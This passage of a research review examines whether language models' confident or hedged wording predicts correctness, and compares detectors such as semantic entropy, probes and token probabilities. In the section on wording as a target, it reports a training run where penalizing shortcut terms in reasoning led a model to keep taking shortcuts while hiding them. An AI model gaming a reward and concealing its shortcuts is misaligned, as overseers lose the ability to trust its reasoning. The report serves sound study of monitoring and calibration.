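Removing more of the bias isn't always better. In a separate test, Fein and colleagues added a label of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and checked whether the label that a reward model preferred matched its accuracy. Fully removing the directions for these labels raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. At one and a half times full strength, the correlation fell to almost nothing for most of the models. The directions seem to contain information about correctness as well as a preference for confident wording.

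Fein and colleagues found that the scores favour wrong answers stated plainly. They didn't train a language model with either version of the rewards, so their results don't show how much of that preference ends up in a chatbot's replies.

### More confidence in an answer labelled as its own

Across the six open models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested, instruction tuning raised average accuracy from 68% to 72%, but also average calibration error from 6 points to 19. The error rose to 22 points when the researchers put the questions into the chat format, which marks the user's and the assistant's turns. Tuned models may well retain a distorted estimate of whether they are right, since the internal signals that Terranova and colleagues measured were generally better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones after instruction tuning.

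Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then tested how the chat format affects confidence. They showed a model a question with one of its four options as the answer, and asked how confident it was that the answer was right. The answer appeared either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had given it, or in the user's turn. They measured confidence in three ways, and converted verbal ratings from "very low" to "very high" into numbers. This table shows how many percentage points more confident a model was, on average, when the answer appeared as its own.

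| Measure of confidence | Six open models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of answering "true" | 15.8 | 7.6 |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 | 11.2 |
| Verbal rating | 26.8 | 22.2 |

The effect was largest for verbal ratings. It also varied a good deal. Llama 3.1 70B's percentages rose by only 1.5 points and its verbal ratings by 2.5. Since only one option can be right, a model's confidence in the four options should add up to 100%. The averages added up to between 135% and 243% when the answers appeared as the user's, and between 198% and 315% when they appeared as the model's own.

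Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is right. If models were mainly trying to please the user, they would have more confidence in the user's answers. However, the multiple-choice test attributed all four options to the model in turn, including ones it would never have picked, so the extra confidence there is a response to being told that it gave the answer. The same pattern appeared with mathematics problems, common misconceptions and exam questions without options.

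This suggests an easy remedy, which is to present the model's answer as the user's before asking for a confidence rating. On the exam questions, doing so reduced the average calibration error by 17.9 points for percentages and 26.1 for verbal ratings. Average confidence fell by about as much, as would happen if the models had simply become less confident about everything. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues don't report a discrimination score, but they note a cluster of wrong options that received up to 60% confidence as the model's own answer and almost none as the user's, so the remedy may also help to separate right answers from wrong ones.

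### Certainty as the default

Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, studied where wording that expresses certainty originates inside one small model, Qwen3-4B, with its reasoning mode switched off. They used short logical stories, so all the evidence was in the prompt. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, and it isn't in the white one. The model can justifiably say that the pencil "might" be in the blue box, but not that it "is".

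The researchers used 300 stories that left the question open and 150 that settled it. They asked the model for an ordinary sentence, an answer with the option of "I don't know", and a confidence score from 1 to 5. When the story left the question open, the model was wrongly certain in 14% of its sentences, 27% of its answers, and 80% of its confidence scores.

The scores may exaggerate the problem. The prompt had the model rate its confidence without first answering the question, so a 5 could indicate high confidence that the story didn't settle the question.

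In ordinary sentences, the model's uncertain wording was a surprisingly good sign that a story leaves its question open, with an AUROC of about 0.93. This is because the model consistently sounded certain when the evidence settled the question. Hedges did far worse as a sign of error in the study by Sadi and colleagues. The tasks are very different, but the contrast suggests that a model's wording can express uncertainty fairly well when the reason for it is visible in the prompt.

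To see how the model produces each kind of wording, Mazzaccara and colleagues used transcoders, which break a model's computation into many small features. Features that were active in both kinds of story contributed most to words expressing certainty, such as "is". Words expressing uncertainty, such as "might", depended on a small group of their own. When the researchers suppressed the 20 most important uncertainty features, correct expressions of uncertainty fell from 99% to 0%. Suppressing the top 20 certainty features had no effect on answers that expressed certainty. In this model, certainty is the default, and uncertain wording appears only when a few features override it. If larger models work similarly, that could help explain why a plain assertion is such weak evidence of accuracy, since the uncertainty features may just not have activated strongly enough.

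Strengthening the same 20 features corrected many of the errors. Raising them to two and a half times their normal strength made 32 of 34 wrongly certain sentences suitably uncertain. Raising them to three times their normal strength changed 30 of 82 unjustified answers to "I don't know", but brought only 1 of 241 overconfident scores below 5.

These tests strengthened the features only in answers the researchers already knew were wrong. Users don't know which answers are wrong, and strengthening the features everywhere could also add hedges to well-supported answers. This happened to some extent on a second task, about whether various events were possible. As the researchers strengthened the features, hedging increased for unlikely events and shifted only slightly for likely ones. But one reply changed from saying that someone "can" start a fire using kindling to saying that someone "could",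 although kindling is meant for starting fires.

### The same words in different tasks

The third premise, that words keep their meaning across tasks, has the least support because two studies, one by Liu, Zong and colleagues and the other by Liu and Cohan, found that a model's markers change order between sets of questions.

Reward models could be one cause. AllenAI-Llama-8B preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer 63% of the time on the trivia questions that Fein and colleagues used, but only 6% of the time on school mathematics. A language model trained on its scores might learn to write "I'm not entirely sure" in answers about trivia and omit it in answers about mathematics, regardless of its accuracy on either. Nobody has shown that this happens, but if it does, the same hedge would mean different things in different subjects.

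### When wording becomes the target

If developers reward more honest wording directly, a model can change its words without changing anything else. Kalai and colleagues give the example of models that begin too many replies with "Certainly", which a developer can fix with a single dedicated test. Removing the word affects little else about the reply, so the same wrong answers would remain.

A Google training run shows how much a model's words can differ from its behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and contributed to no production model, so the results don't describe Gemini 4 Argon itself.

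During the run, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. Anyone who only counted the terms would have thought that the model was improving. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them, which a search of the reasoning for admitted shortcuts would miss, rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run with the reasoning no longer visible, the terms stayed about as frequent as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in the first run.

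This is only an analogy, because the run concerned shortcuts, not hedges. But penalizing expressions of doubt could likewise teach a model to stop writing "I'm not sure" while it keeps guessing, and rewarding the phrase could teach it to add it to every answer.

Prompts can fail in the same way. When Liu and Cohan tried a stronger prompt, their models' hedges became even less distinct. The AI reviewers that Liao and colleagues studied favoured defensive writing, so training a model on scores from similar reviewers could also produce more hedges without making them more informative.

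A reward that takes correctness into account is harder to exploit. Suppose a developer turns the ranking that Fein and colleagues propose into points, with 3 for a plain right answer, 2 for a hedged right answer, 1 for a hedged wrong answer and 0 for a plain wrong one. If the chance of being right is p, a plain answer earns 3p on average, and a hedged one earns

2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p.

Hedging then raises the average score only when p is below 50%. At 30%, the hedged answer averages 1.3 points and the plain one 0.9. At 90%, they average 1.9 and 2.7, so hedging every answer would lower the model's score.

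The scheme needs someone who knows the right answer, which is feasible for exam questions and dates. A reward model that has to judge correctness itself would sometimes reward a wrong answer that was stated plainly. Questions that experts haven't settled have no answer key, so the developer would have to grade the wording against the evidence instead.

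## How well different detectors find confident errors

A model's wording is a weak guide to correctness. Sadi and colleagues found an AUROC of only about 0.56 for hedges. Finding confident errors therefore requires another signal, and most of the alternatives require information beyond the answer itself.

| Detector | What it needs | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | The answer | Almost nothing |
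| Decisiveness rating | The answer and a second model | Almost nothing with a small model, a paid request with a large one |
| Stated percentage | A prompt that asks for one | A few extra words |
| Agreement between repeated answers | The chance to ask again, and a way to group answers by meaning | Often ten times the original cost |
| Token probabilities | Access to the probabilities | Almost nothing |
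| Probe of internal activations | The model's weights, and a set of answers already marked right or wrong | Little, once trained |
| Check against evidence | A source, a log or a test | A search and a careful reading |

### Rating how sure a text sounds

No word list can include every phrase that weakens a claim. A list might include "perhaps" but miss "if memory serves", which weakens a claim just as much. A decisiveness rating avoids this problem by having a second model read the whole sentence and score how sure it sounds.

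In September 2025, Tao, Yeh and colleagues trained a small language model to rate how confident an answer sounds (*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*). They had four LLMs write answers at five levels of confidence, sampled 10,000 of them, and paid people to rate how confident each one sounded from 0 to 100. The small model, trained on these ratings, was typically off by about 7 points on new sentences. GPT-5 was off by about 17 points with a prompt from earlier research and 14 with a simpler one. The small model rated the answers from one test in 1.3 seconds, while GPT-5 with the earlier prompt took more than ten minutes and cost $3.12.

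The comparison probably makes the small model look better than it is. Tao and colleagues discarded about three quarters of the 50,000 human ratings, mostly for being too far from the average for their confidence level, and tested only sentences that kept at least three ratings. That removes much of the disagreement a rater would face in practice. Tao and colleagues say that 30% and 70% would both be reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple".

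Even a perfect rater would measure only tone, not whether the model had any grounds for the claim.

### Asking for a percentage

A user can instead prompt any model to give its confidence as a number. In a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The questions covered trivia, science, logic, reading and the detection of false answers. On average the models reported 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

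Overconfidence was greatest on hard tests, such as logic problems from a law school admission exam. On the easy science and reading questions, nearly all the models were underconfident. To vary difficulty without changing the subject, the researchers also gave each model a person's sex and minimum age, and asked it to guess the age at death. The model stated its confidence that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and the researchers took the real probability from US life tables.

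| Margin allowed | Average stated confidence | Real probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

Between the hardest and easiest versions, the real probability rose by 82 percentage points and stated confidence by only 46. When confidence changes less than accuracy, hard questions tend to show overconfidence and easy ones underconfidence. Michael and colleagues point out that people show the same pattern, and that the average of 88% against 79% partly reflects how many hard questions the tests contained.

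The five reasoning models did much better on the age questions. Their stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the real probability, compared with 0.48 for the other six models. The study dropped 54 responses in which a model wrote something like "maybe" or "I'm not sure", because the registered plan didn't include a way to score them.

Inflated confidence estimates can still rank answers usefully. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to estimate its chances of resolving each of 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its estimates averaged 61.7%, far above the observed rate of 10.3%, but their AUROC was 0.714. A mathematician shouldn't take a stated 60% at face value, but would do better to start with the conjectures given the highest estimates than to pick at random.

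Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that stated confidence also rises when a prompt presents the answer as the model's own, by up to 19.5% on school mathematics problems.

### Asking the same question ten times

Repeated sampling involves asking the model the same question several times, grouping the answers by meaning, and measuring how spread out the answers are across the groups. Grouping matters because "1923" and "It opened in 1923" are the same answer. A second language model usually does the grouping by judging whether two answers imply each other.

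The usual measure of spread is *semantic entropy*,

H = −Σ p ln p,

where p is the share of answers in each group and the sum runs over all the groups. Suppose ten answers about the village library fall into four groups:

| Answer | Times given | Share (p) | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1923 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| 1932 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| 1913 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| 1928 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1 | 1.09 |

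The entropy is 1.09. Ten different dates would give ln 10, or 2.30, and ten identical ones would give 0. A detector flags an answer when its entropy is above a threshold, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would flag this one.

If the library opened in 1932 but the model answers "1923" all ten times, the entropy is 0, the same as if it had given the correct date every time. No entropy threshold can separate the two cases, and asking a hundred times wouldn't help if the model kept repeating "1923".

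*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls these self-consistent errors. It found that larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or even more. Entropy can therefore be worse at detecting a larger model's errors, even though there are fewer of them. In a hypothetical example where models repeat every right answer every time, self-consistent errors always tie with right answers on entropy. If a small model makes 28 inconsistent and 12 self-consistent errors in 100 answers, the best possible AUROC for entropy is 0.85. If a larger model makes 8 inconsistent errors and still makes 12 self-consistent ones, the best possible AUROC falls to 0.70.

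The paper tested four types of detector, and all of them did poorly on self-consistent errors. A probe that also used the internal activations of a second LLM did better. Different models often make different self-consistent errors, so a second model may not share the false date.

### Reading the token probabilities

Token probabilities take almost no extra computation to use, but many commercial services don't reveal them. On a multiple-choice question, the confidence is the largest of the probabilities for the letters A to D, after scaling them to add up to 1.

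An open answer has many tokens, most of which have no bearing on whether the answer is right. Suppose "The library opened to the public in 1923" consists of seven predictable tokens with a probability of 95% each and a date with 20%. The average is 86%, although the date, the only token that matters, is probably wrong. Terranova and colleagues give this as a reason why average token probability, which measures fluency more than factual correctness, worked poorly when they removed the answer options.

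Reasoning causes a different problem for token probabilities, because an answer that already appears in the reasoning trace will get a high probability whether or not it is correct. Michael and colleagues encountered this problem when they compared token probabilities with stated confidence in GPT-4o and two Llama models. They found stated confidence slightly better calibrated in many cases. Terranova and colleagues found the opposite on multiple-choice questions, but their models answered with a letter without reasoning first.

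A related method, P(True), shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and reads the probability the model assigns to "true". It needs the same access and one more request.

### Probing a model early in its reasoning

A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally, to predict whether its final answer will be right. Researchers run the model on questions with known answers, save the activations at a chosen point, and train the probe on them. They then apply the probe to new questions.

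*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) tested two models with 8 billion parameters on 750 easy and 750 hard mathematics problems. After only four tokens of reasoning, a probe had an AUROC of 0.84 for predicting whether the final answer would be correct. A predictor that combined the trace length so far with uncertainty about the next token never exceeded 0.59.

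Four tokens aren't enough to solve anything, so the probe may mostly be detecting how hard the problem is. One of the models, Qwen3-8B, solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones. Those rates imply that 82% of its errors, but only 27% of its right answers, came from hard problems. Someone who knew nothing except which group a problem belonged to would therefore get an AUROC of

0.5 + (0.82 − 0.27) / 2 ≈ 0.77.

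After four tokens, the probe's AUROC was 0.77 within the easy group and 0.72 within the hard group. These lower figures better indicate how well the probe would pick out errors among problems of similar difficulty. But problems within each group still differ in difficulty, so the figures don't show that the probe can tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same problem.

Difficulty also distorts the results later in the trace. The model finished the easier problems sooner, so the later measurements covered mostly hard ones. This made the probe's AUROC seem to fall as reasoning went on, as if the signal were fading, although performance within each group stayed roughly constant.

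David also stopped every answer at 512 tokens, which cut off 566 of the 1,500 traces. Some of the "errors" may therefore be unfinished answers, in which case the probe was partly predicting length. The study tested the probe on only one set of mathematics problems.

### Several methods on the same questions

The figures in this table are comparable only within a column, because the questions and models differ. The first three columns come from Tao and colleagues' tests on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last comes from Terranova and colleagues, who gave five smaller models exam questions in seven languages, without answer options.

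| Method | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-235B | Five models, exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording, ordinary prompt | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.51 | – |
| Wording, told to hedge | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Stated percentage | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.53 | – |
| Repeated answers | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.75 | – |
| Token probabilities | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| P(True) | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.60 | – |

With an ordinary prompt, the wording of answers was no better than guessing at identifying errors in these three models. Telling the models to hedge when unsure helped, as it did for all 11 models that Tao and colleagues tested on SimpleQA. Repeated sampling did well in all three, but token probabilities did about as well with a fraction of the computation. Stated confidence percentages ranged from fairly useful to almost useless, depending on the model.

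The SimpleQA figures include refusals, which count as answers with zero confidence. That makes sense for measuring whether a model knows its limits, but it can hide a failure to find confident errors. A model that declined half the questions it couldn't answer and gave every other answer in the same confident tone would have an AUROC of 0.75, even though its tone couldn't distinguish its wrong answers from its right ones. This may be why wording seemed to predict errors well for GPT-5 mini on SimpleQA (0.76 with an ordinary prompt) but poorly on NQ-Open, an easier set of factual questions (0.54).

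Tao and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B to choose wording that matched its semantic entropy. With an ordinary prompt, the AUROC of its wording on NQ-Open rose from 0.50 to 0.73, which is as good as repeated sampling and takes much less computation. On SimpleQA it rose only to 0.58. This kind of training will also teach the model to state a wrong answer confidently if it repeats that answer every time, because such answers have low entropy.

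In the multilingual study, token probabilities were best at separating correct from incorrect answers on multiple-choice questions, but neither method was much use on open questions. Methods that work on single-letter answers may therefore fail on answers written as sentences.

### Readers as detectors

Most people have only the text to judge an answer by, so their reliance on confident wording matters as much as any detector's AUROC. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, prompted GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models to express their certainty in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. GPT-4o used strong expressions such as "I am 100% sure" in 80% of its Mandarin answers and weak ones such as "I think" in 59% of its Japanese answers. Across the five languages, 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers to exam questions were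 wrong, compared with 49% for the smaller Llama model.

The researchers then tested bilingual readers in every language except Mandarin, in which the models produced too few weak expressions. Participants saw a hard geography question and the opening of a reply, such as "I think it's…", without the answer. They chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
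|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers relied on strong wording | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o wrong when strongly worded | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Both | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

The last row multiplies the other two to estimate how often a reader would accept a wrong answer from GPT-4o when the answer is strongly worded. It covers only strongly worded answers, which GPT-4o gave less often in Japanese than in English. But Japanese readers relied on hedged replies more in Japanese than in English, so the extra hedges protected them less than a count of hedges would suggest.

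On average, readers relied on 65% of strongly worded replies. They couldn't see the answers, so they couldn't be more suspicious of the wrong ones. A reader who goes by tone alone will look up about a third of strongly worded answers, whether they are right or wrong. Rathi and colleagues add that people rely on plain assertions even more than on strong wording, and models mostly write plain assertions when nobody asks about their confidence.

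### Judges that are also language models

Developers often use one model to check another's work, but this helps only if a confident tone doesn't bias the judge. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, had five small open models compare pairs of summaries with the same content. Rewriting one summary to sound more assertive, without changing its facts, raised the share of verdicts in its favour by 4 to 11 percentage points. The judges' explanations often praised the rewritten summary in terms that matched its new tone.

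Telling the judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency made the problem slightly worse, with shifts of 8 to 14 points. A stricter procedure nearly eliminated it:

1. The judge writes notes on each summary and quotes the passages that support them.
2. It scores the summaries using only those notes, which it can no longer change.
3. It adds up the scores and gives a verdict.

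With this procedure, the shift was at most 2 points. It also made the judges declare more ties, which leaves less room for a shift. The ties can't fully explain the small shift, because the list of criteria also produced many ties and didn't help. The study reports no margins of error, and it measured whether preferences were stable, not whether the judges found mistakes.

A confident claim can also make a model abandon a correct answer. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (Ni, 2026) retested Qwen3.5-27B on 300 questions it had answered correctly in all seven earlier attempts, this time with a note in the prompt recommending a wrong option. Notes that said "The answer is B" caused 16 percentage points more errors than notes that said "I think the answer is probably B, but I am not sure", so leaving out the hedge was enough to increase errors, even without a certainty word. When a persuasive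 false argument followed the note, the difference was 27 points.

One defence is to have the judge work out its own answer first. On less secure questions that Qwen had initially got right, a wrong note without an argument left it with a wrong answer 27.6% of the time. That fell to 1.9% when its earlier reasoning was in the conversation. But including the reasoning also made Qwen's initial errors harder to correct. A note naming the right option corrected 80% of them without the reasoning and 23% with it.

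Evidence is a better basis for judging a claim than the judge's own opinion. Checking each claim against a source or log, as FaithDetector does for agents' reports, is also the most direct of these methods for catching a false date that a model repeats every time, if a reliable source exists. The judge, which may be another model, still has to read the source carefully.

### A new subject or language

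A detector that works well on one set of questions can do much worse when the same questions are asked in another language. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, gave seven open models the same exam questions in English and 16 African languages. Token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. On a smaller set of the questions, the AUROC of the models' stated confidence fell from 0.71 to 0.54.

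The models were also only half as accurate in the African languages, so the questions may have been harder for them. Hard questions weaken the signal in English too, where the AUROC was 0.54 on the hardest tenth. When Grimbly compared the African answers with English questions hard enough to produce the same accuracy, the gap almost disappeared. When Grimbly instead matched questions by their difficulty in English, most of the gap remained, but the models were still less accurate in the African languages at almost every difficulty level. The data aren't enough to tell whether the confidence signal itself is worse or the translated questions are harder.

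Either way, the models can answer far fewer questions at an acceptable error rate. Suppose a developer wants the error rate in an African language to be no higher than in English, and so lets a model answer only the questions it is most confident about. The models could answer 7.6% of the questions. If token probabilities had ranked every right answer above every wrong one, the models could have answered 50.8%.

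Recalibrating the probabilities separately for each language cut the average calibration error from 0.43 to about 0.05, but the models could still answer only 7.5% of the questions, because recalibration doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence.

Repeated sampling did even worse by this measure. In all three models tested, even the answers with the most agreement had an error rate above the English one. Increasing the samples from 10 to 40 barely improved the AUROC.

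When Grimbly had software translate the African-language questions into English first, the gap at equal English difficulty shrank by about a quarter.

### A new model

Replacing the model can change which detector works. On SimpleQA, Tao and colleagues found that wording was a strong signal for Claude Sonnet 4 when the prompt told it to hedge (0.82), while its stated percentages were useless (0.49). For GPT-5, percentages worked better (0.72) than wording (0.53). Models from the same family can differ just as much. With the same instruction to hedge, wording scored 0.80 for GPT-5 nano and 0.81 for GPT-5 mini, far above the larger GPT-5.

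*ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 leading models 200 private questions and found that newer models didn't always report their confidence more accurately. The most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, and several did worse than a calibrated baseline that guessed at random. Calibration generally improved with more reasoning effort and larger model size.

Of these detectors, a probe depends most on a particular model, because it reads that model's internal activations and normally needs retraining when they change. Repeated sampling and evidence checks work the same way with any model, but a threshold chosen for one model may flag too many or too few answers from the next. It is safest to grade a fresh sample of answers by hand after every model update and measure the detector again.

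### When only 2% of outputs are wrong

Many of these tests used hard questions, but errors may be rare in ordinary use. Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs and 2% are wrong, giving 200 errors and 9,800 correct outputs. If the user sets the detector to catch 80% of the errors, it catches 160.

The number of false alarms depends on how much the scores of right and wrong outputs overlap. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, the results are:

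| AUROC | Correct outputs flagged | False alarms | Warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 46% | about 4,460 | 3% |
| 0.85 | 27% | about 2,610 | 6% |
| 0.95 | 7% | about 670 | 19% |
| 0.99 | 0.7% | about 70 | 70% |

A detector with an AUROC of 0.75, about what repeated sampling achieved on SimpleQA, gives 28 false alarms for every real error it flags. At an AUROC of 0.95, four warnings in five are still false. For half its warnings to be right, the detector could flag no more than 1.6% of correct outputs (160 out of 9,800). FaithDetector comes close, since about 44% of its warnings would be right at its published rates.

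People soon ignore an alarm that is nearly always false, but the same scores can help reviewers decide what to check first. If a reviewer has time to check 200 of the 10,000 outputs, a random selection would contain about four errors. Under the same assumptions, the 200 outputs that a detector with an AUROC of 0.85 ranks as riskiest would contain about 49. The reviewer would still miss the other 151 errors. If the detector relies on agreement between answers, the missed errors would include any that the model repeats every time.
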